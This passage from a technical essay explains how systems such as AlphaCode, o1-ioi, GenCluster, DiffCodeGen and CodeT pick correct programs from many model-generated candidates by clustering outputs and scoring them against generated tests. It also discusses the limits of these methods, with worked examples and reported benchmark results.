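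Rounding the totals before the test only moves the disagreement to other readings. Rounded to two decimal places, both totals above become 0.60, and both programs leave the valve open. But if another set of readings gives totals just below and just above 0.605, they round to 0.60 and 0.61, and the programs disagree again.

Even copies of the same program can disagree in this way. Knight and Paul Ammann proposed running several copies on slightly altered versions of the input, hoping that some would avoid the special values that trigger a fault. They noted that voting becomes complicated when the altered inputs fall on different sides of a boundary where the correct output changes.

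Tolerances also make it harder to count votes. One output may be within the tolerance of a second, and the second within the tolerance of a third, while the first and third are too far apart. The tester then has to decide whether all three agree. In the seismic experiment, a tolerance of 0.001% suited the first step but would have rejected most of the later outputs. A tolerance wide enough to accept all the final outputs would have accepted almost any output.

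### When a task has several right outputs

Sometimes the specification permits several outputs. If two routes between a pair of towns tie for shortest, one correct program may return the first and another the second. A tester can compare the lengths instead, but must also check that each route exists and has the reported length. Otherwise, a program could pass by printing the right length beside an impossible route.

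In other cases, experts have not settled what the right output is. Wilson describes a 2019 comparison of five programs that process sonar echoes from the seabed. Maps that different programs make from the same data often differ by more than 5 decibels, which is about a threefold difference in echo strength. The researchers traced some of the disagreement to different scientific assumptions and some to different methods of calculation. A majority vote among these programs would show which assumptions are most popular, but those assumptions could still be wrong.

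Yang and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by restricting the test programs. The version of Csmith they described generated no floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions, so the tester could require checksums to match exactly. Together, the C standard and Csmith's safety checks allowed each program only one output on a given type of machine.

The compilers were also mature and usually right. The newest version of GCC mistranslated only about 0.005% of a million random test programs. The compilers also came from separate code bases, which is hard to arrange. *Floating-Point Symbolic Execution* describes two research teams that had independently added the same feature to KLEE, a program-testing tool, and called the chance to compare their work a "rare opportunity".

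The seismic packages had some of the same advantages as the compilers, since separate companies had written them from published mathematics and used them for years. But nobody could work out the true answer when two packages disagreed. With compilers, a researcher could cut the test program down to a few lines and work out from the C standard what it should print.

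## AlphaCode and its successors: grouping programs by their outputs

The Csmith study compared a few mature C compilers that were usually right, whereas a language model can generate a million programs for a hard programming problem, nearly all of them wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a DeepMind system that picks a handful of programs from a set like this. It runs the programs and groups those that print the same outputs, a step that several later systems have adopted.

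DeepMind designed AlphaCode for programming contests. On Codeforces, a contest website, each problem has an English description and one or more example tests, each giving an input and its correct output. A contestant submits a program, and the site runs it on hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all. Li and colleagues limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem, so it had to choose ten programs without seeing the hidden tests.

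### From a million programs to ten

1. A language model writes up to a million programs for the problem, half in Python and half in C++. To vary them, the system adds a random difficulty rating and random topic labels to each request.
2. The system runs every program on the example tests and discards those that fail. This removes about 99% of the programs, and on about one problem in ten it leaves none.
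3. A second model, trained to write test inputs from problem descriptions, writes 50 new inputs. It does not write the expected outputs. (CodeT, a method from the same year, has the model guess those as well.)
4. The system runs up to 8,192 of the surviving programs on the new inputs. Programs that print the same output on every input form a behavioural cluster.
5. The system submits one program from the largest cluster, then one from the next largest, and so on, up to ten. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it goes back to the largest and submits another program from it.

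Clustering helps avoid redundant submissions and decide which programs to submit first. Many of the surviving programs do the same thing in different code, so a random choice would waste submissions on programs that all pass or all fail together. Submitting one program per cluster avoids this even if agreement is not evidence of correctness, but starting with the largest cluster makes sense only if it is. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because programs can be wrong in many ways while correct ones tend to behave alike. They were relying on a low *c*, the chance in the earlier calculation that two wrong outputs match.

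### Eight programs and three inputs

Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list of one or more whole numbers. The example test is the list 2, −5, 4, 1, with the answer 5, from the run 4, 1. Eight programs pass this test. The input model then generates three more lists, one of which is invalid because it is empty.

| Programs | Output for 3, −1, 2 | Output for −3, −1, −2 | Output for the empty list |
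|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | −1 | −1000000000 |
| C, D | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| E, F, G | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| *Right output* | 4 | −1 | none |

All eight programs scan the list and keep a record of the best sum so far. A and B start the record at minus one billion, so that any real sum will replace it. C and D do the same but print 0 if the list is empty. These four programs are correct. E, F and G start the record at zero, so they can never report a negative sum. H wrongly begins a new run at every negative number.

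The first submission comes from the largest cluster, which contains E, F and G, and it fails. The second comes from one of the two correct pairs and passes.

The empty list did harm here because it split the four correct programs into two pairs, which would otherwise have formed the largest cluster. But if the input model had never written the list of negative numbers, only the empty list would have separated A and B from E, F and G, and C and D would have ended up in the same cluster as the wrong programs. No output is right for an empty list, but the number a program prints there depends on its starting value, and E, F and G are wrong on negative lists because their starting value is bad. Li and colleagues note that invalid inputs can still help to group programs, but that some clusters will mix correct and incorrect programs, and correct programs may be spread over several clusters.

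Correct programs can also give different outputs for the same valid input if a problem has several right answers. Li and colleagues estimated that this was true of about a quarter of the problems in their validation set, which they used to tune the system.

### What the size of a cluster measures

A large cluster shows that the model often writes programs that behave this way, but the behaviour may be wrong. As with a plurality vote, drawing more samples cannot correct a common mistake.

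Li, Key and Ellis (2022), in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis*, therefore treat cluster size as one clue among several. They use problems with trusted tests to fit a formula that converts the clues into a probability that a program is correct. The system can decline to answer when this probability is below a threshold. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, raising the threshold until every answer was right reduced the share of solvable problems answered correctly from 93.4% to 44.4%.

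Cluster size is a much safer guide with ten submissions than in a majority vote. Let *q* be the share of the surviving programs that are correct, and suppose that the correct programs all fall into one cluster. Any wrong cluster at least as large also has a share of at least *q*, so there can be at most (1−*q*)/*q* of them. If *q* is more than 1/11, that is fewer than ten, so the correct cluster must be among the ten largest. With *k* submissions, any *q* above 1/(*k*+1) is enough, which for a single submission means an ordinary majority. By comparison, when *q* is 1/11, ten programs picked at random include a correct one only 61% of the time.

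When *q* is below 1/11, choosing clusters by size can be worse than picking programs at random. Suppose *q* is 5% and ten different wrong behaviours have 9.5% each. The correct cluster then ranks eleventh and the system always fails, while ten random picks would succeed 40% of the time.

Filtering on the example tests makes *q* large enough for this to work. The person who set the problem wrote those tests independently of the model, so they will expose a mistake even if every sample contains it, provided the mistake affects one of the examples. On the problems that AlphaCode's largest model (41 billion parameters) solved, an average of 1.47% of its samples passed the example tests. On a problem with that pass rate, filtering multiplies the proportion of correct programs by 68. Without the filter, correct programs would make up at most 1.47% of the pool, and dozens of wrong behaviours could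 be more common.

The example tests are only a limited check on correctness, since the problems have fewer than two on average. With a million samples, the largest model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests for 92% of the validation problems, but it solved only 34% with clustering and ten submissions.

### How much clustering gained in 2022

Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the ten submissions passed the hidden tests. They compared clustering with choosing at random from the programs that passed the examples.

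| Model and problems | Samples per problem | Solved without clustering | Solved with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, validation set | 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion parameters, test set | 100,000 | 27.7% | 29.6% |
| 1 billion parameters, validation set | 1,000 | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 billion parameters, validation set | 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 28.4% |

For the larger model, clustering solved only about four more of the 117 validation problems and three more of the 165 test problems. The researchers chose the number of test inputs by trying different values on the validation set, which may have inflated the validation result. The figures for the smaller model are more reliable because they average over several separately trained models.

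Clustering could hardly have helped the smaller model at 1,000 samples. On the problems it could solve, about 1.4% of its samples passed the example tests, which leaves about 14 programs from which to choose ten submissions. A million samples would leave about 14,000, so the choice of which ten to submit matters a great deal.

In ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, AlphaCode's average rank was within the top 54.3% of contestants. Where a problem allowed several correct outputs, Li and colleagues replaced the example output shown to contestants with the one that most human solutions gave. This affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved, and they acknowledge that it gave AlphaCode a slight advantage.

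Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor that follows the same plan. The filter removed about 95% of the samples and left an average of 50,000 programs per problem. The system kept the ten largest clusters, and a scoring model trained to estimate whether a program is correct chose one program from each. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems in 12 contests, compared with 25% for the original. Much of this improvement must have come from the better language model, because AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's result with a million. If 5% of 100 samples pass the filter, about five programs remain, few enough to submit them all without clustering.

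### OpenAI's olympiad system

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, which competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Each of the six problems is divided into separately scored subtasks, and a contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

For each subtask, the model wrote 10,000 programs. It also wrote generators, which print random test inputs, and validators, which check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. It collected 256 such inputs and clustered the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them.

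In the example above, correct validators would have rejected the empty list, and the four correct programs would have formed the largest cluster. But the 75% rule is itself a vote among untrusted programs. If most of the validators make the same mistake about the rules, they will reject inputs that the hidden tests contain, or accept ones that the problem forbids.

OpenAI's system ranked clusters by the average score of their programs rather than by size, so a cluster of two programs could outrank a cluster of 2,000. It scored each program with a learned function and subtracted penalties for failing the example tests or causing errors on the generated inputs. It also lowered a cluster's score for each submission already made from it. OpenAI set the weights by simulating submissions to earlier olympiads, for which it had the correct answers.

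Marks received during the contest gave the system a second outside check. Once a program had earned full marks on a subtask, the system treated its outputs as the right answers for that subtask, as a tester would use a reference implementation. For any larger subtask that included the solved one, it discarded candidates whose outputs differed from those answers on the smaller subtask's inputs.

o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score was 362, just enough for a gold medal. The selection procedure therefore recovered about 28% of the points that the submission limit would otherwise have cost.

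In OpenAI's tests on Codeforces, most of the benefit of selecting among o1-ioi's programs came from the example tests. Without any selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the examples raised this to 2092, and the rest of the procedure, including the clustering and the learned scores, raised it to 2214.

### A slow program to check a fast one

The same paper covers o3, a later model with more reinforcement learning. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that tried every possibility, and compared its outputs with those of the fast program it meant to submit. In OpenAI's published example, o3 ran both programs on random strings of one to four letters, all a's and b's, and the outputs matched.

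The slow program is the kind of pseudo-oracle that Davis and Weyuker proposed. It deserves more trust than another attempt at the fast program. Contestants usually need a shortcut to meet a contest's time limits, and shortcuts are easy to get wrong. A brute-force program can follow the problem's definition almost word for word. For the problem about runs of numbers, it would add up every possible run and keep the largest sum. It would need no rule for when to begin a new run, so it could not contain H's mistake. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the two methods should have different hard inputs, so their failures should be less correlated than those of two programs that use the same shortcut.

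But if the model has misread the problem, both programs will probably follow the misreading. Suppose it writes program E, which starts its record at zero and so prints 0 for the list −3, −1, −2. If this is a slip, a brute-force program will print −1, and the difference will expose the error. If the model has instead misread the problem as allowing an empty run, whose sum is zero, its brute-force program will also print 0, and the two programs will agree on every list. An example test with only negative numbers would reveal the misreading, because someone who understood the problem wrote the expected output.

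The comparison is also limited to inputs small enough for the slow program to handle, so it will usually miss the fault in a fast program that runs out of time on a long list or fails when a sum is too large for its number type.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same olympiad problems, with about a thousand samples for each. It submitted the 50 programs per problem on which o3 had spent the most computation and scored 395.64, passing the gold threshold without any clustering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that techniques such as the brute-force check made the hand-designed clustering unnecessary. The scores do not establish that, because this version of o3 was a stronger model with newer training data, and OpenAI did not report how it would have scored without the checks.

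### GenCluster and the tournament

In October 2025 a team at NVIDIA returned to clustering with GenCluster, which Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. The system uses gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. For each subtask of the 2025 olympiad, the model wrote 5,000 programs, 100 generators and 100 validators. GenCluster kept 100 inputs under the same 75% rule and grouped programs with identical outputs. It dropped any cluster whose programs printed nothing on one of the inputs.

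It then held a tournament in which each cluster was represented by its program with the longest written reasoning. Each representative played ten matches against those of randomly chosen clusters. In each match, a language model read both programs and picked the better one. The system ranked the clusters by wins and submitted programs from the top of the ranking, starting with the last subtask of each problem, which was usually the hardest.

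GenCluster scored 446.75 out of 600, enough for a gold medal and ten points above the highest silver-medal score. Samadi and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same 5,000 programs per subtask.

| How the system chose what to submit | Score |
|---|---|
| Random programs, no clusters | 300.10 |
| Programs with the longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
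| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common on each input | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, ranked by the judge's average score | 441.11 |
| Tournament, ranked by wins (GenCluster) | 446.75 |

Submitting from the largest clusters first, as AlphaCode did, was no better than choosing at random. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, because a model that rarely writes a correct program will seldom produce a large cluster of correct ones. Here *q* is below the safe level. GenCluster also has no stage that filters programs on the example tests, so its clusters can include programs that AlphaCode would have discarded at the start.

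The tournament made a difference of 147 points compared with ranking by size. A judge that reads the problem and the code can favour a small cluster over a large one, but it may misread the problem the same way the programs' author did. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge that superficial features such as code style can sway judges. They did not try a tournament without clusters, so the table does not show how much the grouping contributed. The scores come from one pool of programs for one olympiad, and the six-point difference between the last two rows could easily be chance.

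With more test inputs, clusters mixed good and bad programs less often, but they also became smaller and more numerous, so selection did not become uniformly easier. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens (fragments of text), and judging them in the tournament took another 7.3 billion.

NVIDIA has since moved on to repairing programs as well as choosing among them. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes GenCorrect, which repeatedly generates, evaluates and revises programs. A system that used it scored 535.4 during the 2026 olympiad under the contestants' limits on time and submissions, while the best human contestant scored 498.27.

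### Finding inputs that separate programs

All these systems depend on inputs that make right and wrong programs behave differently, and random generators are poor at finding them. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 programs per problem and selected one by voting on their outputs. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, voting with 16 of the official test inputs, but without the official outputs, worked much better than voting with 64 random inputs.

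Ma and colleagues then trained a model to find an input on which two programs differ. The reward was 1 for a valid input that separated the programs, 0 for a valid input that did not, and −1 for an invalid input. On the same olympiad problems, voting with this model's inputs worked better than voting with the official ones. The system can check that an input separates two programs by running them, without knowing the right output, but it still relies on the vote to decide which program is right.

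### Similar behaviour instead of identical behaviour

When programs are grouped by identical outputs, a single odd input can split the correct ones into different groups. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) instead scores each program by how often its outputs match those of the other programs, averaged over all the inputs. In the example of the eight programs, this rule ranks C and D first, although E, F and G form the largest cluster. C and D print the most common output on every list: 4 (from seven programs), −1 (from five) and 0 (from six). H's output is wrong on the first list, but its −1 on the second still raises the scores of C and D.

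GenCluster drops a cluster if its programs crash on any input, while *Semantic Voting* (2026) treats the type of error as an output. Under the second approach, if a program crashes on one badly chosen input, its outputs on the other inputs still count, although the system prefers clusters without errors when such clusters exist.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* introduced DiffCodeGen in May 2026. DiffCodeGen groups programs by how similarly they behave and does not need example tests. It starts with 18 programs for a task and gets inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that keeps altering inputs and saves those that make a program execute new parts of its code. It then runs all 18 programs on the saved inputs. The distance between two programs is the fraction of inputs on which they behave differently. DiffCodeGen repeatedly merges the closest programs or groups until two groups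 remain, then takes the larger group and returns the program with the smallest total distance to the others in it.

DiffCodeGen fuzzes one of the 18 candidates, picked at random in the basic version, to get the inputs for comparing them all. The paper calls this candidate the "reference solution", though it is not a reference implementation and its outputs count no more than any other candidate's. The choice of candidate could still bias the comparison. If it lacks the code for some special case, the fuzzer is less likely to save an input that would trigger that case in the other programs. The paper argues that the choice should matter little because all the candidates attempt the same task. For tasks that ask for a function, DiffCodeGen also needs a small model-written program to feed inputs to the fuzzer. In the 3% to 8% of cases where that program does not work, DiffCodeGen returns the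 "reference solution" without comparing it with anything.

On one version of LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, DiffCodeGen raised the share that GPT-4.1 nano solved from 47.4% to 54.4%, and the share that the stronger GPT-5 nano solved from 88.5% to 91.2%. DiffCodeGen beat a majority vote on model-written tests for six of seven models. It also used far less time and computation, because it needs almost no further calls to a language model.

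The grouping accounts for little of this gain. When the researchers skipped it and took the most central of all 18 programs, GPT-4.1 nano still solved 53.4% of the problems. Dividing the programs into two groups beforehand added one percentage point, or about five of the 511 problems.

The paper acknowledges that most of the candidates may share a misconception, but says that the larger group contains correct programs for the vast majority of tasks. That claim calls for more caution, because GPT-4.1 nano failed on about 233 of the 511 problems even with DiffCodeGen's help. The larger group contained less than 60% of the candidates on only 22 problems, so it contained 60% or more on at least 211 of the failures. Some of those groups may have contained dissimilar programs, because the system always ends with two groups however much the programs differ. Still, a large group clearly did not guarantee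 that the program DiffCodeGen returned was correct.

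## CodeT: scoring solutions and generated tests against each other

AlphaCode's second model wrote only test inputs. CodeT (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has a language model guess the outputs too, which produces complete tests, many of them wrong. CodeT still uses these tests, by looking for a group of programs that all pass the same group of tests.

### From one model to a passing matrix

CodeT needs no training and no trusted tests, only a model that can write code.

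1. The model writes a set of candidate programs, usually 100 per problem. Chen and colleagues first deleted any worked examples from the problem, so that the model could not copy them into its tests.
2. The same model writes the tests. Its prompt contains the problem description, the function's header with an empty body, a comment asking for a check of the function's correctness, and the word "assert", which begins a test in Python. The model continues with an input and an expected output. A hundred requests, with at most five tests kept from each, give up to 500 generated tests.
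3. The system runs every program on every test and records the results in a passing matrix.
4. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group, together with the tests it passes, is a consensus set.
5. It multiplies the number of programs in each consensus set by the number of tests, and returns any program from the set with the highest score.

CodeT's groups differ slightly from AlphaCode's behavioural clusters, which require identical outputs. If a test expects 4 and two programs return 5 and 7, both fail, and CodeT may still group them together. On a hard task, a model writes many programs that return zero or nothing whatever the input. These programs form a large behavioural cluster, but CodeT scores them badly because they match few of the tests' expected outputs.

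### Consensus in noisy data

CodeT is modeled on RANSAC ("random sample consensus"), which Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles published in 1981. For example, to fit a straight line to a set of points that includes some wild errors, RANSAC picks two points at random, draws the line through them and counts the other points close to it. After many attempts, it keeps the line with the most points nearby. Bad points rarely line up with each other, so RANSAC seldom keeps a line drawn through two of them.

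CodeT uses a program and a test in place of the two points. If the program passes the test, the pair is a guess at what the function should do. CodeT then collects every program that passes exactly the same tests as this one, along with those tests, and counts the program-test pairs. With only a few hundred programs, a computer can check every pair, so CodeT can find all the consensus sets without picking pairs at random.

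Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return the square of a number. Programs *x*₁ and *x*₂ pass tests *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, while program *x*₃ passes *y*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄ and *y*₅. The following programs and tests would produce that pattern.

| Generated test | *x*₁ and *x*₂ (square the number) | *x*₃ (doubles the number) |
|---|---|---|
| *y*₁: 3 gives 9 | pass | fail |
| *y*₂: 2 gives 4 | pass | pass |
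| *y*₃: 0 gives 0 | pass | pass |
| *y*₄: 3 gives 6 | fail | pass |
| *y*₅: 1 gives 2 | fail | pass |
| *Score* | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

The doubling program passes more tests, but no other program behaves like it, so the squaring programs win.

### When the larger group passes fewer tests

The same thing happened on a real problem called below_threshold, where the function must return true if every number in a list is below a threshold *t*. In one consensus set, 61 correct programs passed 218 tests. In another, 30 programs passed 226 tests but wrongly treated a number equal to *t* as below the threshold. The correct set scored higher, with 61 × 218 = 13,298 compared to 30 × 226 = 6,780.

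In their experiments, however, Chen and colleagues replaced the number of programs in the product with its square root, because they thought that passing more tests was better evidence than having more programs that behave alike. For example, one program that passes five tests ties with five programs that pass one test under the plain product, but wins by 5 to 2.2 with the square root. The square root worked better for all three of the main models they tried.

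They published counts for six problems in all, which show how much the choice of rule matters.

| Problem | Mistake in the wrong set | Correct set | Wrong set | Winner by product | Winner with square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below_threshold | accepts a number equal to *t* | 61 programs, 218 tests | 30 programs, 226 tests | correct | correct |
| below_zero | looks for any withdrawal, not a negative balance | 79 programs, 248 tests | 6 programs, 255 tests | correct | correct |
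| remove_vowels | leaves capital vowels in | 31 programs, 170 tests | 41 programs, 147 tests | wrong | correct |
| sort_array | adds up the whole list | 3 programs, 158 tests | 4 programs, 138 tests | wrong | wrong |
| prime_length | treats 1 as a prime | 9 programs, 222 tests | 20 programs, 205 tests | wrong | wrong |
| minSubArraySum | starts a new sum at the wrong moment | 7 programs, 96 tests | 16 programs, 102 tests | wrong | wrong |

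In all six cases, the set with more programs has the higher product. The sets differ by at most 16% in the number of tests they pass, but by as much as a factor of 13 in the number of programs, so the program count decides the result. Taking the square root of the program count weakens this effect just enough for the correct set to win on remove_vowels, by about 947 to 941. Among sets that pass similar numbers of tests, CodeT behaves much like a plurality vote. The tests do more to eliminate sets that pass very few of them.

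Both formulas are rules of thumb. A later method, B4, replaces them with a score derived from Bayesian probability. Another system, ZeroCoder, uses agreement between a model's programs and tests as a training reward.

### Two assumptions and one author

Chen and colleagues assume that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs are diverse, so two of them will rarely pass the same set of tests by chance.

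The first is true in a narrow sense, because the model never sees a program when it writes a test. This precaution helps tests detect faults. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five recent models, leaving out the most obvious faults, and asked the same models for tests. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. Asking the model to reason step by step did not eliminate this difference.

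But a model can misread a description in the same way when it generates the solutions and the tests, even in separate requests. Eckhardt and Lee showed that programs drawn independently from one population still fail together on difficult inputs. Similarly, a difficult description can affect both the programs and the tests.

Suppose a description has one tempting misreading. A share *a* of the programs and a share *b* of the tests follow it, and all the others are right. Suppose also that programs pass only the tests that follow the same reading as they do. With *N* programs and *M* tests, the wrong consensus set scores *abNM* and the correct one scores (1−*a*)(1−*b*)*NM*. The wrong set wins if

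*a* + *b* > 1.

If 60% of the programs misread the description, CodeT can still choose correctly, but only if fewer than 40% of the tests make the same mistake. When one model writes both the programs and the tests, their error rates, *a* and *b*, may well be close, and the tests add little. If both rates are 0.4, the correct set wins by a factor of 2.25, and if both are 0.6, it loses by the same factor. A vote among the programs alone would pick the same winner in both cases. Taking the square root does not change the winner when *a* and *b* are equal.

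*Coding Triangle* (2025) provides some evidence that a model's programs and tests share mistakes. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs' pass rate was up to 40% higher than on the official tests. When the model wrote random inputs and the researchers took the outputs from correct programs, the increase was at most 5%. This suggests that weak inputs account for only a small part of the difference, and that many of the expected outputs match the programs' mistakes. The models' programs still failed some of their own tests, so the tests exposed some errors.

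Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, collected evidence on the second assumption. They sampled 30 programs per problem from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and grouped those that behaved alike. In 12% of the cases where at least one program was right, a wrong group was larger than every correct group. The wrong programs were also far from evenly spread over different behaviours. On a scale where 1 means that every wrong behaviour is equally common, GPT-4o scored 0.645, DeepSeek-V3 0.569 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, 0.397.

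Problems with several right answers are also difficult, because a generated test accepts only one of them. In one example from Dai and colleagues, a program must replace the question marks in a string with letters so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. For "??" and "a", a test that expects "aa" would fail a correct program that returns "ab". GPT-4o wrote a correct program for this problem only 7% of the time, while its most common mistake appeared 23% of the time.

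### What CodeT gained in 2022

Chen and colleagues tested CodeT mainly on Codex, OpenAI's family of code-writing models at the time. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved with one submission and compares CodeT with rules that use only part of the information CodeT uses.

| How the system chose a program | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
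| Single program, no selection | 33.5 | 39.0 | 47.0 |
| Largest behavioural cluster, as in AlphaCode | 39.6 | 41.6 | 55.1 |
| Consensus set with the most programs | 41.2 | 44.4 | 55.9 |
| Consensus set with the most tests | 29.9 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Both (CodeT) | 44.5 | 50.2 | 65.8 |
| *At least one of 100 programs correct* | 77.4 | 84.1 | 92.1 |

For code-davinci-002, the strongest of the three models, CodeT closed 42% of the gap between no selection and always finding a correct program if there was one. Counting tests alone did worse than no selection for the two weaker models, probably because too many of their tests were wrong, but it did better than counting programs alone for the strongest model. Combining the two counts worked best for all three.

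The comparison with AlphaCode covers only its clustering step, because Chen and colleagues had removed the example tests that AlphaCode uses as a filter.

CodeT improved results much less on harder problems. On CodeContests, DeepMind's collection of competition problems for AlphaCode, it raised the share solved by code-davinci-002 from 0.7% to 2.1%. The model had written at least one correct program among 1,000 for 13.9% of the problems, so CodeT usually failed to pick a correct one when it was available. On APPS, another collection, the share rose from 27.2% to 34.6% for introductory problems but only from 1.8% to 2.2% for competition-level ones.

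A few trusted tests helped far more on these problems. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues put an example back into each description and rejected any program that failed the examples supplied with the problem.

| Problems (percentage solved) | No selection | CodeT alone | Example filter alone | Filter, then CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 29.3 | 47.3 | 43.6 | 49.6 |
| APPS, competition | 2.5 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
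| CodeContests | 1.0 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 9.6 |

On CodeContests, the filter solved three times as many problems as CodeT, and applying CodeT after the filter did not help. Chen and colleagues blame the poor quality of the generated tests.

Weaker models also improved when they used the better tests written by code-davinci-002. On HumanEval, code-cushman-001 rose from 44.5% to 47.1% and code-davinci-001 from 50.2% to 52.0%. Two openly available models gained more, with InCoder rising from 20.6% to 26.8% and CodeGen from 36.7% to 47.7%. Some of CodeGen's improvement may come from having more tests, since it produced an average of only 56 usable ones per problem, compared with code-davinci-002's 391. Quantity has limited value, though, since ten tests per problem gave code-davinci-002 half of its full improvement.

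### Misreadings and toxic tests

With code-cushman-001, CodeT failed on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had written a correct program. These were about 42% of the problems for which the model had written one. Chen and colleagues examined the failures by hand and attributed a fifth of them to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, overlooked special cases and missing import statements. They attributed the rest to the model's failure to understand the description.

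In sort_array, one of the ambiguous problems, a program must sort a list in ascending order if "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The phrase is meant to be the sum of the first and last numbers. For the list 2, 1, 4, that sum is 6, so the correct output is 4, 2, 1. Four of the model's programs instead added every number from the first to the last, got 7, and returned 1, 2, 4.

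Three programs followed the correct reading and passed 158 tests, while the four wrong ones passed 138. The wrong set therefore won, scoring 4 × 138 = 552 against 3 × 158 = 474, though one more correct program would have reversed the result. The two readings give the same order whenever the numbers between the first and the last add up to an even number, so about half of all random lists cannot distinguish them. Tests on those lists added equally to both test counts, which made the relative difference between them smaller.

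The minSubArraySum task is to find the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. The programs and the tests both tended to contain the same mistake. The wrong programs start a new run when the current sum is negative, which is the right rule for finding the largest sum, so for the list −1, −2 they return −2 instead of −3. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of misunderstanding the most common reason for failure, because the model keeps producing programs and tests based on the same wrong idea.

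CodeT calls a generated test toxic if at least one generated program passes it but the reference implementation fails it. Not every wrong test is toxic. If a test for the squaring function expected 10 for an input of 3, probably no program would pass it, and it would add nothing to any score. A test that expects 6 for the same input is toxic because the doubling program passes it. In below_threshold, the wrong programs passed eight more tests than the correct ones, so at least eight of the tests were toxic. Models that wrote more accurate tests also tended to write fewer toxic ones.

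Finding toxic tests without a reference is difficult because the only evidence is the same passing matrix. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses CodeT's consensus sets to discard tests instead of choosing programs. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the tests against each other. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by their results on the others, and looks at whether the programs that pass the excluded test rank higher than those that fail it. If the programs that pass rank lower, the simpler of its two versions gives the test no weight.

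Sun and colleagues call a test misleading if wrong programs are more likely to pass it than correct ones. They examined tests written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, using only problems with both correct and wrong programs and only tests that some programs passed and others failed. About 19% of these tests were misleading on HumanEval and 26% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Their method can tolerate many misleading tests if the good ones outweigh them. On 52 MBPP problems where the good tests didn't outweigh the misleading ones, the stronger version of the system chose a correct program only 16 times.

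### CodeT with newer models

In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied CodeT to seven newer models, all small enough to run on modest hardware. Each model wrote ten programs per problem. The problems came from LiveCodeBench and HumanEval+, which has HumanEval's problems but stricter hidden tests.

| Model | HumanEval+: one program | HumanEval+: CodeT | LiveCodeBench: one program | LiveCodeBench: CodeT |
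|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.9% | 63.5% | 12.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 64.7% | 72.4% | 16.9% | 21.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 82.6% | 86.3% | 73.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 78.6% | 74.9% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.5% | 86.8% | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.0% | 86.4% | 82.6% | 87.8% |

CodeT helped every model on both sets, by an average of 3.8 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 4.6 on LiveCodeBench. These gains are much smaller than the 18.8 points for code-davinci-002, but the newer models had less room to improve. Perfect selection, which picks a correct program whenever one of the ten is correct, would have added about 12 and 14 points respectively, so CodeT captured roughly a third of the possible improvement. The results were also uneven, with Qwen3-14B gaining only 0.2 points on LiveCodeBench,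 where perfect selection would have added nine.

Cho and colleagues' method, SEP, averaged 82.6% and 64.7%, against CodeT's 79.3% and 61.1%. Like AlphaCode, it first removes programs that fail the example tests. It then uses a solver to look for inputs on which the remaining programs differ, and picks a program from the largest group in which the solver finds no difference. Without the example filter, SEP's averages fall to about 78.2% and 60.7%, slightly below CodeT's. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from the trusted examples, as in the 2022 experiment with CodeContests.

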